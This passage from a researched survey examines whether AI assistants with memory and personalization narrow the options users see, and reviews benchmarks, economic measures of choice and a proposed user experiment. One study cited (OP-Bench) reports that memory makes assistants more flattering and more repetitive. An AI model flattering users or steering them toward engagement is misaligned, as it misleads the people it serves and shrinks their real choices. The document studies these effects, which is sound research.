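Suggestions can also be narrow, depending on how a company chooses them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* that about a fifth of the people who open one large AI assistant leave without starting a conversation. The team, from ByteDance, built a system that suggests opening questions based on a person's earlier conversations. They trained it to favour questions that people were likely to click and that would lead to more use, and also rewarded variety within each list.

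The new suggestions raised the click rate by about 9.4% over the assistant's existing ones, but raised the share of people who started a conversation by only about 0.13%. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 94.25%, but its results are in parts per thousand.) When Zheng and colleagues retrained the system on more recent data, predicted engagement rose, but the number of interest categories its questions covered fell from 6.25 to 5.28. The questions also favored subjects such as entertainment more heavily than the interests they were based on. The menu on the ticket page covered the whole catalogue, while these suggested questions show each person a few things the assistant can do, chosen largely by how likely that person is to click.

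## Assistants that remember the user

Many AI assistants keep information from earlier conversations and use it to answer new requests. This can save people from repeating themselves and bring up options that suit them better. It can also keep leading them back to something they once said they liked.

Assistant memory usually relies on software that extracts facts or preferences from past conversations and stores them outside the language model. When the user sends a new request, the software searches for related entries, usually by comparing vectors. It adds the best matches to the request, and the model answers the combined text.

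Memory systems differ mainly in what they store. Mem0 keeps short facts and determines whether each new one should add to, update or delete what is already stored. MemoryBank keeps conversations along with summaries of events and a portrait of the user. A-Mem writes notes and links related ones, while MemoryOS sorts material into short-, medium- and long-term memory. The simplest method, naive retrieval, stores conversations unchanged and fetches whole sessions.

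### How alike answers are without memory

Assistants tend to name the same few brands to users they know nothing about, and they often repeat themselves on other subjects too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the answers as vectors. For 79% of requests, the average cosine similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 (the maximum is 1). Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

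These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% of them also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for the shared topic.

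The original study also had no human baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added one, using requests that volunteers had answered in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Using different models therefore lowered similarity about half as much as using different people did. Each request had only about three human answers, so the human figure is less certain for any single request.

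Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided using vectors by asking 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. A single word made up at least 80% of the answers in 28 of 96 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

For longer answers, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this standard, most of the leading models of the time gave fewer than three different answers in ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes appropriate. One person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep naming the same one, but a group of people will name several, and an assistant that gives everyone the same answer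 loses that variety.

### A thousand questions with a preference in the background

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory makes answers more repetitive. They used a language model to extract preferences from real conversations with AI assistants. For each preference, a model then wrote a question in the same category but about a different situation. If someone had wanted Python for a small cloud program, for example, the new question would ask for a programming language for some other purpose. The model that wrote the questions never saw the preferred option, but a later check confirmed that this option was still a reasonable answer. The preference was therefore related closely enough to the question for memory software to find it, but it wasn't an obvious reason to recommend the same option again.

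The team kept only questions that produced varied answers without memory. One model answered each candidate question five times, and the entropy of its answers had to exceed 1.4 bits. Five answers split 2, 2 and 1 would pass at 1.52 bits, but not 3, 1 and 1, at 1.37 bits. This excluded questions with one dominant answer, so the results do not measure how often memory narrows answers in everyday use.

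The final benchmark has 1,000 questions. For each one, the team mixed the conversation containing the preference with up to 50 unrelated conversations in the same language. Six models then answered every question ten times without memory, ten times with the full history and ten times with each of five memory methods. An AI judge grouped answers using the definition from NoveltyBench. Its groupings agreed with those of two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

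The main measure, class entropy, is the entropy of these groups. If ten answers split into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the entropy is 1.85 bits, which gives an effective number of 3.6 answers. If they split into groups of 8 and 2, the entropy is 0.72 bits and the effective number is 1.6.

| What the model received | Average entropy (bits) | Effective number of answers | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
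| Question only | 1.19 | 2.3 | – |
| Question and full history | 1.19 | 2.3 | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | 0.92 | 1.9 | −21.8% |
| Naive retrieval | 0.90 | 1.9 | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | 0.71 | 1.6 | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | 0.70 | 1.6 | −39.9% |
| mem0 | 0.61 | 1.5 | −46.7% |

(The last column averages the percentage changes for the six models, so it can differ from the change in average entropy.)

Across the five memory methods, entropy fell by an average of 34.1% compared with no memory. This means the effective number of answers fell from about 2.3 to 1.7, or by roughly a quarter. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the model the team used for most of its further tests, the share of questions that got the same answer all ten times rose from about 6% to 34%. Answers also matched the stored preference more often where variety fell most.

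In one case, a French-speaking user had praised the American jazz guitarist Pat Metheny. The test question was "Name one musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event." In ten tries without memory, GPT-5.6-Luna named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each. With four of the memory methods it named Metheny all ten times, and with MemoryOS nine times. In four of the ten answers with naive retrieval, the model chose Metheny to represent France.

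### Why the full history had no average effect

The full history contained the same preference but did not reduce average entropy. Access to the information is therefore not enough to explain the loss, and Tan and colleagues conclude that how memory systems process it plays an important part. However, the effect of the full history varied by model. Entropy fell by about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5 and slightly for the two GPT models, but rose for the other three.

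Processing can mean selecting part of the history or rewriting it, and the results point more clearly to selection as the cause of the narrowing. Naive retrieval rewrites nothing but still reduced entropy by 22.8%. The effect was larger when it fetched one session instead of the usual five, and the number of different answers GPT-5.6-Luna gave per question fell by 1.27 from 3.56. With one stored item, the number fell by 1.13 for mem0 and 1.15 for MemoryBank. The full history may bury a preference among dozens of unrelated conversations, whereas retrieval puts it right beside the question. A direct test would give the model only the conversation containing the preference, then only a one-sentence version of it, and compare the answers.

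*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same mechanism. Memory systems retrieved even entries that were unrelated to the question. After adjustment for length, the models' attention weights, which affect how strongly each part of the text influences the answer, were on average more than twice as high for memories as for the question.

Across the benchmark's 1,700 cases, giving assistants memory lowered their scores for avoiding irrelevant personal details, flattery and repetition by 26% to 61%. Elaborate memory systems generally scored worse than simple retrieval. On repetition, however, two Qwen models gave their most similar answers with simple retrieval, so rewriting memories does not always make answers more alike.

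### Remedies that failed, and one left out

Tan and colleagues tried several ways to restore variety:

- Rewording the question ten ways increased variety, but it did so without memory too, so the gap remained.
- An instruction to give unique answers had little effect on its own.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, helped little beyond the normal level of 1.0.
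- More reasoning tended to reduce variety slightly.
- Retrieving more memories usually helped a little, and longer histories helped more. With 100 unrelated conversations instead of none, the loss with MemoryOS fell from 1.27 different answers to 0.40. Neither change removed the loss.

The rewording and the instruction came from NoveltyBench, but the method that worked best there was not included. With that method, Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, and three models then roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. A user who is recommended Metheny could likewise ask for another musician. This might work well with memory switched on, but the user would have to suspect that there are better options.

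### Repetition for one user, variety for everyone

Each question in MemBubble asks for a single item, so the benchmark measures how often an assistant repeats itself across separate requests. A person who asks once gets one item with or without memory. Entropy cannot show whether memory makes that item less suitable, or whether the assistant would leave out good options if someone asked for a list of ten.

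Memory could also make answers vary more across users. Suppose ten people with ten different favourite musicians ask the Metheny question. Without memory, seven might get Yo-Yo Ma and the other three might each get a different name, for an effective number of 2.6 across the group. If memory gives each person their own favourite, that number rises to 10, but each person who keeps asking gets only one name. Personalized podcasts on Spotify had a similar but much weaker effect. MemBubble did not measure variety across users.

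The histories were also fixed. In real use, accepting a suggestion could strengthen the stored preference, and rejecting it could correct the record. The benchmark therefore shows narrowing at one moment but does not test whether it grows over time, as the filter bubble thesis predicts.

Some users also want an assistant to follow their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written using memories about them and one without. With an ordinary instruction to use memories where appropriate, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the instruction encouraged personalization wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. When the instruction was to use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer, memory had a small lead, 43.3% to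 40.6%.

The researchers picked pairs in which memory changed the answer substantially, so these percentages do not describe ordinary conversations. They suggest that when repeating a preference makes a real difference to the answer, it is unwelcome about as often as it is welcome. The judgments were also somewhat unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

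### Useful options missing from a longer answer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, an August study, come closer to measuring the breadth of a list. They combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented users and collected about 20 possible suggestions for each request from the models' answers. They then identified which suggestions would be useful to each user and calculated

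recall = useful suggestions in the answer / all suggestions useful to that user

Average recall across 13 models was 81% with no personal information, 55% with retrieved conversations, 43% with a user profile and 40% with both. The profile listed traits such as age, health and preferences. Every request included the profile, whereas the software first determined whether to retrieve conversations, which may partly explain the profile's larger effect. The missing options varied with traits such as gender and age.

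The fall of about 42 percentage points is large, but recall penalizes any short answer. If ten suggestions would suit someone and the assistant names the best four, it scores 40%, although the person may prefer those four to a list of ten. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a separate regression in the paper estimates much smaller reductions, about 5.5 points for a profile and 2.5 for memory if the estimates are on the same scale. The researchers also wrote the stored conversations to encourage personalization, so these results come from a stress test.

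When models were asked to consider first whether the personal information was necessary, many stopped mentioning irrelevant details, but this restored few of the missing options. GPT-5.4-mini's recall rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% without personalization. An answer can therefore look less personalized and still leave out most of the useful options, and users can't easily notice the omissions.

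### Deciding when a preference applies

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models can tell when to use a user's preference. In its main example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. For each pair of preference and request, the correct response was to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions or let it determine the answer. If a model let a preference determine an answer that should have included general suggestions, the researchers called this a "filter bubble" error.

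People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while the four models did so 6% to 38% of the time, even when told to judge whether it applied. Feng and colleagues report that more capable models did worse, but the evidence is mixed, since the smallest model scored lowest when there was only one preference to judge. All four models are now old, and the preferences and requests were synthetic.

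The study also offers a more promising remedy than those tried in MemBubble. For each possible meaning of a request, the model predicts how the user would have worded it and compares that with the actual wording. For example, someone who wanted energetic music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep. The model also estimates how plausible each meaning is given the stored preferences, then picks the one that ranks best on both counts.

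Feng and colleagues report that this method resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. The model correctly judged about 55% of the individual preferences in those cases with an ordinary prompt and 83% with the new method. The method also reduced filter bubble errors in the benchmark. Running it on MemBubble's questions would show whether judging preferences better also restores the variety that memory removes.

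## Measuring whether an assistant widens or shrinks a user's options

An assistant that names three products shows fewer options than a results page that lists forty. The user may still have more to choose from in practice, if the three suit them and most of the forty do not. Entropy and the Gini index can't show whether this is the case, because they don't measure whether anyone would want the items. Economists have developed several ways to compare sets of options, and computer scientists have measured which items users could get a recommender to show them.

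### Why three simple rules lead to counting

Economists call the set of things a person can choose an opportunity set, or a menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus that satisfies three rules:

- Any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom, since neither gives a choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
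- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

They proved that the only consistent ranking that follows all three rules is by number of options. Suppose there are four headphones, A, B, C and D. By the first rule, A alone offers as much freedom as C alone. Adding B to both menus shows that A and B together offer as much as C and B. B alone also equals D alone, and adding C to both shows that B and C offer as much as D and C. So the menu of A and B offers as much freedom as the menu of C and D, whatever the four products are like. Repeating these steps shows that any two menus of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second rule means that a longer menu always offers more than a shorter one.

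Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced the result mainly to the first rule. He kept that rule but weakened the other two, so that an extra option could leave freedom unchanged and the third rule applied only to adding options. The rankings that satisfy these revised rules all count options up to some maximum and ignore the rest. With a maximum of four, a menu of four pairs of headphones offers as much freedom as one of forty. This is closer to how people shop, but it still gives four broken pairs the same score as four good ones.

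The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first rule because it ignores how good the options are. Someone whose only option is to walk home has more freedom in any useful sense than someone whose only option is to hop home on one leg.

A count also treats near-duplicates as separate options. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, credit Pattanaik and Xu with the standard example of a traveller who can already take a blue car and gains the option of a red one. In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed grouping options so that every pair in a group is similar, then counting the groups. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, says the value of a menu then depends on the coarsest possible groupings.

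Even this leaves room for judgment. Suppose four pairs of headphones cost $50, $60, $70 and $80, and two pairs are similar if their prices differ by no more than $10. Grouping the $50 pair with the $60 pair and the $70 pair with the $80 pair gives two groups. Grouping the $60 and $70 pairs instead gives three, and no two of those can be merged. A full rule has to specify which grouping to use, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Basteck and Lojkine avoid having to decide what counts as similar by treating two outcomes as the same only if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have.

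### The value of the best option

Another approach is to value a menu by its best item, regardless of how many options it has. Adding menu B to menu A then increases the value only if B contains something better than everything in A. Ryan traces the formal version to the economist David Kreps in 1979.

This measure handles quality well, but it gives no value to unchosen options. In Foster's example, a graduate whose only permitted career is civil engineering, her favourite, scores as high as one who picks it from a wide range. By the same logic, an assistant that names only one product could score perfectly if it is the right one.

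The difficulty is that assistants, and often the users themselves, are unsure what that is. Foster therefore considers people with several possible preferences, any of which may turn out to be the real one when they choose. One menu then offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. Where the possible preferences have probabilities, a menu gets a single number:

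menu value = Σ (probability of a need × value of the best option for that need)

In an invented example, a buyer is equally likely to end up using headphones mostly on trains or mostly at home. Model A scores 9 out of 10 for trains and 5 for home, model B scores 8 and 5, and model C scores 2 and 9. The menu of A and B is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, and the menu of A and C is worth 9. C adds more to A than B does, even though both menus have two options and C is the worst of the three on trains. If the buyer were certain to use the headphones on trains, neither B nor C would add anything to A.

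How much a user loses by seeing only a short list therefore depends on how well the assistant knows what they need. If no order of preference can be ruled out, one version of Foster's method amounts to counting the options, because any option might be somebody's favourite.

The value in the formula has to come from the user or an independent judge. If a researcher used the assistant's own estimates of fit, its top recommendation would be the best option by definition, and the test could never find a loss.

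### Coverage of suitable options

Coverage is the share of all suitable options that a system shows. Wang and colleagues measured it in their study of personalized advice, where they called it recall. Some recommender researchers instead divide the number of categories shown by the number in the catalogue. This requires no judgment about suitability, but showing categories the user dislikes also raises the score.

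If each suitable product is equally likely to be the one a buyer would like most, coverage equals the chance that the list includes that favourite. For example, if 20 products suit the buyer and a system shows six of them, both are 30%. Basteck and Lojkine prove a more general version of this result for systems that always give people the best item on their menu. Under that condition, longer menus give better results on average, but people and shopping agents often fail to pick the best item from a long list.

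All these measures treat an option as either on the menu or off it. A jacket on page nine of the results fits neither category. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) describes the philosopher's proposal to let options belong to a menu by degrees. Côté was concerned with weakness of will, where a person may not manage to take an option that is open to them. The same idea suits the effective option set. A researcher can estimate the probability that a user would find each suitable product with ordinary effort, then add those probabilities to measure the size of the set. Ten suitable products that each have a 5% chance of being found would count as half an option.

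### What users could get by changing their behaviour

Reachability describes what a system could show if the user acted differently, whereas coverage describes what it shows by default. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) define an item as reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would get it recommended. The difficulty of reaching it is the size of the smallest change that works, measured for example by how far the new ratings are from the old ones. They then calculate recourse, the percentage of unseen items that a given user can reach, and availability, the percentage of all items that at least one possible user can reach.

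Some items are unreachable for every user. For example, a film service might score each film for action and humour, multiply each score by the user's taste for that quality, and recommend the film with the highest total.

| Film | Action | Humour | Total for a user with tastes of 1 and 1 | Total for a user with tastes of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
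| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Film C never comes first, because A or B beats it for anyone who likes action or humour, and D beats it for anyone who dislikes both. If each film is a point on a graph, C lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Dean and colleagues prove that when a system of this kind recommends one item at a time, it can recommend only items at the corners of the shape that encloses all the points.

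Real models use many more numbers per film, which leaves more films at corners. The team tested models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from MovieLens. The audit found that about 60% of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100 when the model used 16 numbers per film, and about 99% when it used 256 or 512. These are minimum figures, because the audit's quick check can miss some reachable films. The films that failed the check were less popular on average, although some popular ones failed too.

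A more complex model gives a user more recourse only if the user has enough ways to influence it. People with long histories who could revise all their old ratings could reach more films with the larger models. When they could only react to five new films, the smaller models gave them more recourse. Users could also reach slightly more of the catalogue when those five films were chosen at random than when they were the five with the highest predicted ratings, probably because the predicted favourites resemble each other and reactions to them give the model less information about what else the user might like.

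Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the idea to systems that choose partly at random. For each user and item, they calculate

maximum reachability = highest probability of the recommendation that any permitted action can produce

Dividing a film's maximum reachability by its chance of appearing without any special action by the user gives the "lift", which measures the user's influence. If a film normally has a 0.01% chance of appearing and the best possible set of ratings raises that to 2%, the lift is 200. More randomness raised the average film's maximum reachability but lowered the lift, so users were more likely to come across a given film by chance but had less influence over whether it appeared.

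The method can also separate bias that users could correct from bias they couldn't. Curmei and colleagues let users on MovieLens give any rating to the next ten films the system would have recommended. They measured the correlation between how often each film appeared and its average rating from all users. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match exactly.

| Model | Correlation with default recommendations | Correlation when users do their best to reach each film |
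|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both models favoured highly rated films by default. Users could have offset much of this with matrix factorization, but almost none of it with the neighbourhood model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films. The next ten films were similar to one another, so rating them had little effect on the model's predictions for less similar films.

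Curmei and colleagues also prove that a company can, in principle, make items reachable without giving up accuracy. Adding one more number to each film's description can move every film to a corner without changing any current prediction. The proof assumes that users can rate enough sufficiently different films and can give ratings of any size, so a real site with five-star ratings might not achieve this.

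Reachability is an upper limit on what users can do. A film may be reachable only by someone who gives dozens of carefully calculated ratings, far more effort than users ordinarily make. An older meaning of the term is closer to ordinary browsing. *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems* (2015) examined whether simulated users could get from item to item by following recommendation links. When the users' browsing was kept within practical limits, none of the standard networks in the paper's two datasets was navigable, though simple ways of diversifying the links helped.

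For an AI assistant, the user's actions are requests, and the maximum is not very informative because anyone who types a product's exact name can usually get the assistant to discuss it. A useful test must include only requests a person could make without already knowing the product. Malthouse and colleagues drew roughly this distinction when they compared descriptions of a shopper's needs with phrases from a brand's marketing.

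### Bubble Escape Potential

A user who sees little variety may have a narrow recommender or narrow tastes. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, try to separate the two by having simulated users behave in opposite ways. A language model played 200 users based on real viewing or reading histories. In one run, the users actively tried things outside their tastes. In another, the same users relied on the top recommendations and their existing tastes. Each run had eight rounds, and the recommender learned from the users' choices after each one. Bubble Escape Potential (BEP) is the average over the rounds of

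categories shown to exploring users / categories shown to passive users

A BEP of 1 means that exploring makes no difference, and lower values indicate a more severe bubble, according to the paper. On MovieLens data, a recent model called TiCoSeRec had a BEP of 1.24, while purely random recommendations had 1.35. Across the models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower BEP. The simulation suggests that existing models are often not easy to steer. This is compatible with the proof by Curmei and colleagues, which shows that an accurate system could be easy to steer.

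However, the figure for random recommendations reveals a problem with the measure. A random recommender doesn't respond to what users do, so exploring should not affect what it offers. The exploring users were also set to be as active as possible, and they probably saw more categories because they looked at more pages. If so, part of every BEP score reflects how much the simulated users browsed.

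Because BEP is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how much variety users see. A recommender that shows exploring users 12 categories and passive users 10 has the same BEP as one that shows them 6 and 5. Feng and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a company can't improve its score by diversifying everyone's list by the same proportion. Using a ratio may also explain their most surprising result, that replacing up to 30% of a list with random items slightly lowered BEP. If random items raise exploring users from 6 categories to 8 and passive users from 5 to 7, BEP falls from 1.20 to 1.14 even though both groups see more categories.

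The simulated users' preferences matched those of real ones about 68% of the time, so the scores are better for comparing recommenders than for predicting how real people would fare. For assistants, the most useful part is running the same user twice with different behaviour. A researcher could have the user accept the first list in one run and ask for something different in the other, then report both scores and their ratio.

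### Twenty suitable headphones

These measures can give conflicting results for the same shopping trip. Suppose a shop sells 200 headphones and 20 of them suit a particular buyer. The results page shows 12, six of them suitable, and the buyer inspects four of the 12 at random. An assistant names three, all suitable, and the buyer inspects all three.

| Measure | Results page | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
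| Headphones shown | 12 | 3 |
| Coverage of the 20 suitable ones | 30% | 15% |
| Suitable ones the buyer considers | 2 on average | 3 |
| Chance of considering the buyer's favourite | 10% | 15% |

The results page does better on the first two rows, and the assistant does better on the last two. The last row assumes that each of the 20 is equally likely to be the favourite and that neither system identifies it better than chance. With the assistant, exposure falls, but the buyer considers 50% more suitable options.

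The best option the buyer considers depends on which three pairs the assistant picks. If it picked them at random from the 20 suitable pairs, the best of the three would rank about fifth on average in the buyer's order of preference. With the results page, the best suitable pair the buyer inspects would rank about seventh, and 3% of buyers would find no suitable pair. But an assistant that favours expensive brands might pick the buyer's 10th, 14th and 18th choices. Coverage would still be 15%, because all three are suitable, but the buyer would usually have done better with the results page.

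The example also underrates the results page by assuming that the buyer clicks at random. Real shoppers look at prices, pictures and ratings before they click. If that helped this buyer pick four suitable pairs out of four, the results page would beat the assistant, and if it helped the buyer pick three, the two would tie. If one of the assistant's three suggestions were unsuitable, the buyer would consider two suitable pairs, no more than with random clicking.

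If the assistant gives every buyer with these needs the same three names, people who rely on it never see the other 17 suitable headphones. The results page might also show everyone the same six, but some shoppers would scroll further. If the assistant instead picked three of the 20 at random for each buyer, 20 buyers would together see about 19 of them. Each buyer gets three suitable options in both cases, so looking at one buyer at a time cannot reveal the difference.

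### A test with real people

Researchers could test whether an assistant widens or shrinks people's options by combining methods that have so far been used separately. The design below is a proposal, not an established standard.

Measurement starts with a baseline, such as ordinary search of the same shop, and a list of suitable products compiled without relying on the assistant. Malthouse and colleagues took brands from market research and added any others that came up in trial runs, so their list included both famous brands the models left out and obscure ones they recommended. For headphones, judges could check all 200 against each buyer's written requirements before seeing any recommendations. The list then shows which suitable products the assistant omits. It can mislead if the judges misunderstand what buyers want, or if it leaves out small makers that the assistant also omits. The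 assistant and the baseline must use the same catalogue, or the comparison will partly measure differences in stock.

The researchers then send each request many times and in several wordings. Repeating a request shows whether the assistant rarely names a product or just happened to miss it in one answer, and rewording it shows whether an omission depends on a particular phrase. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 detailed requests for each type of product and merged different names for the same brand, so that a different spelling did not count as a new option. The main danger is in pooling the answers, because fifty answers together may cover every suitable product even when a buyer who asks once sees only three.

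Running the same requests with memory on and off, as MemBubble did, shows whether stored information removes options. Some removals help the user. If the assistant remembers that tight headphones hurt someone who wears glasses, it should leave out tight headphones. The judges therefore need to know what the user has told the assistant before, or they will count sensible omissions as harmful. Invented user histories can also make memory look more intrusive than it is in ordinary use.

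None of these checks involves people choosing anything. To study choices, researchers randomly assign participants to use the assistant, search, or both, and give them a real chance of receiving what they pick, as in the ticket experiment. Random assignment lets researchers measure the tool's effect, but the average can hide large losses for some people, such as those who start with no clear idea of what they want. The group with both tools shows the effect of offering an assistant, which may be small if many people ignore it. A single session is also weak evidence about users who have had months to learn how to ask.

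For each participant, the researchers record what the tool showed, what the person considered and what they chose, to find the stage at which suitable products dropped out. Consideration is the hardest to compare because clicks are a reasonable sign of interest on a results page, but an assistant may give the price and main features in its answer. A person can then consider three products without clicking any, so counting clicks would make the assistant look narrower than it is. Asking people afterwards which products they seriously considered avoids this problem but relies on memory, which is probably better for a list of three than for a page of twelve.

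Finally, the researchers show participants some suitable products that the tool left out and let them switch at no cost. This is the least tested part of the design. In the news-slider study, people were similarly shown a chart of what they had been reading, but they weren't offered different articles. Switching is the most direct evidence that an omission mattered, because a person who switches preferred something the tool hadn't shown them.

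People may also switch because a product is new to them or because they think the researchers want them to. Others will keep their first choice to avoid thinking about it again. A random half of each group should therefore see a second display of suitable products that the tool had already shown them. Suppose 24% of the people in the assistant group who see omitted products switch to one, and 9% of those who see the repeat display switch, while in the search group the figures are 20% and 9%. The omissions then account for about 15 points of switching with the assistant and 11 with search. Only the four-point difference counts against the assistant, since search leaves out good products too.

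To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 24% and 20%, the researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group who see omitted products, and more to allow for the repeat display. The result also depends on which omitted products they reveal. Showing the best of the 17 measures the largest possible loss, while showing a random selection measures a typical one.

### Useful filtering or unnoticed shrinkage

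Three signs help distinguish useful filtering from an unnoticed loss of options: whether users would have wanted what the assistant dropped, whether a modest request brings it back, and whether users know it exists.

The switching rate measures the first. For the second, researchers can make a few follow-up requests that need no special knowledge, such as "anything cheaper?" or "show me some different ones", and count how often the missing product appears. For the third, they can ask participants, before revealing anything, what other kinds of product they think they could have bought. Asking about specific models would reveal the answer.

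The table applies the signs to invented cases.

| What the assistant left out | Would the buyer want it? | Does a modest request bring it back? | Does the buyer know it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired headphones, when the buyer asked for wireless | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cheaper model from a famous brand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refurbished headphones with a warranty | Yes | Yes | No |
| A repairable model from a small maker | Yes | No | No |

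Omitting the wired headphones is useful filtering, and omitting the cheaper model is at most a small inconvenience. The refurbished headphones are easy to get, but the buyer has no reason to ask about them, so the assistant could fix the problem by mentioning them in one sentence. This buyer can't choose the repairable model unless they hear about it somewhere else.

Real products will fall between these cases. In the audit by Malthouse and colleagues, describing a shopper's needs brought up Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets only some of the time. Most American shoppers have probably heard of both brands and could ask for them by name. An unknown maker whose products appeared as rarely would lose far more, and so would the people those products suit. The audit doesn't show whether shoppers would have wanted these products, so a test of the assistant's answers also needs the experiment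 with people.
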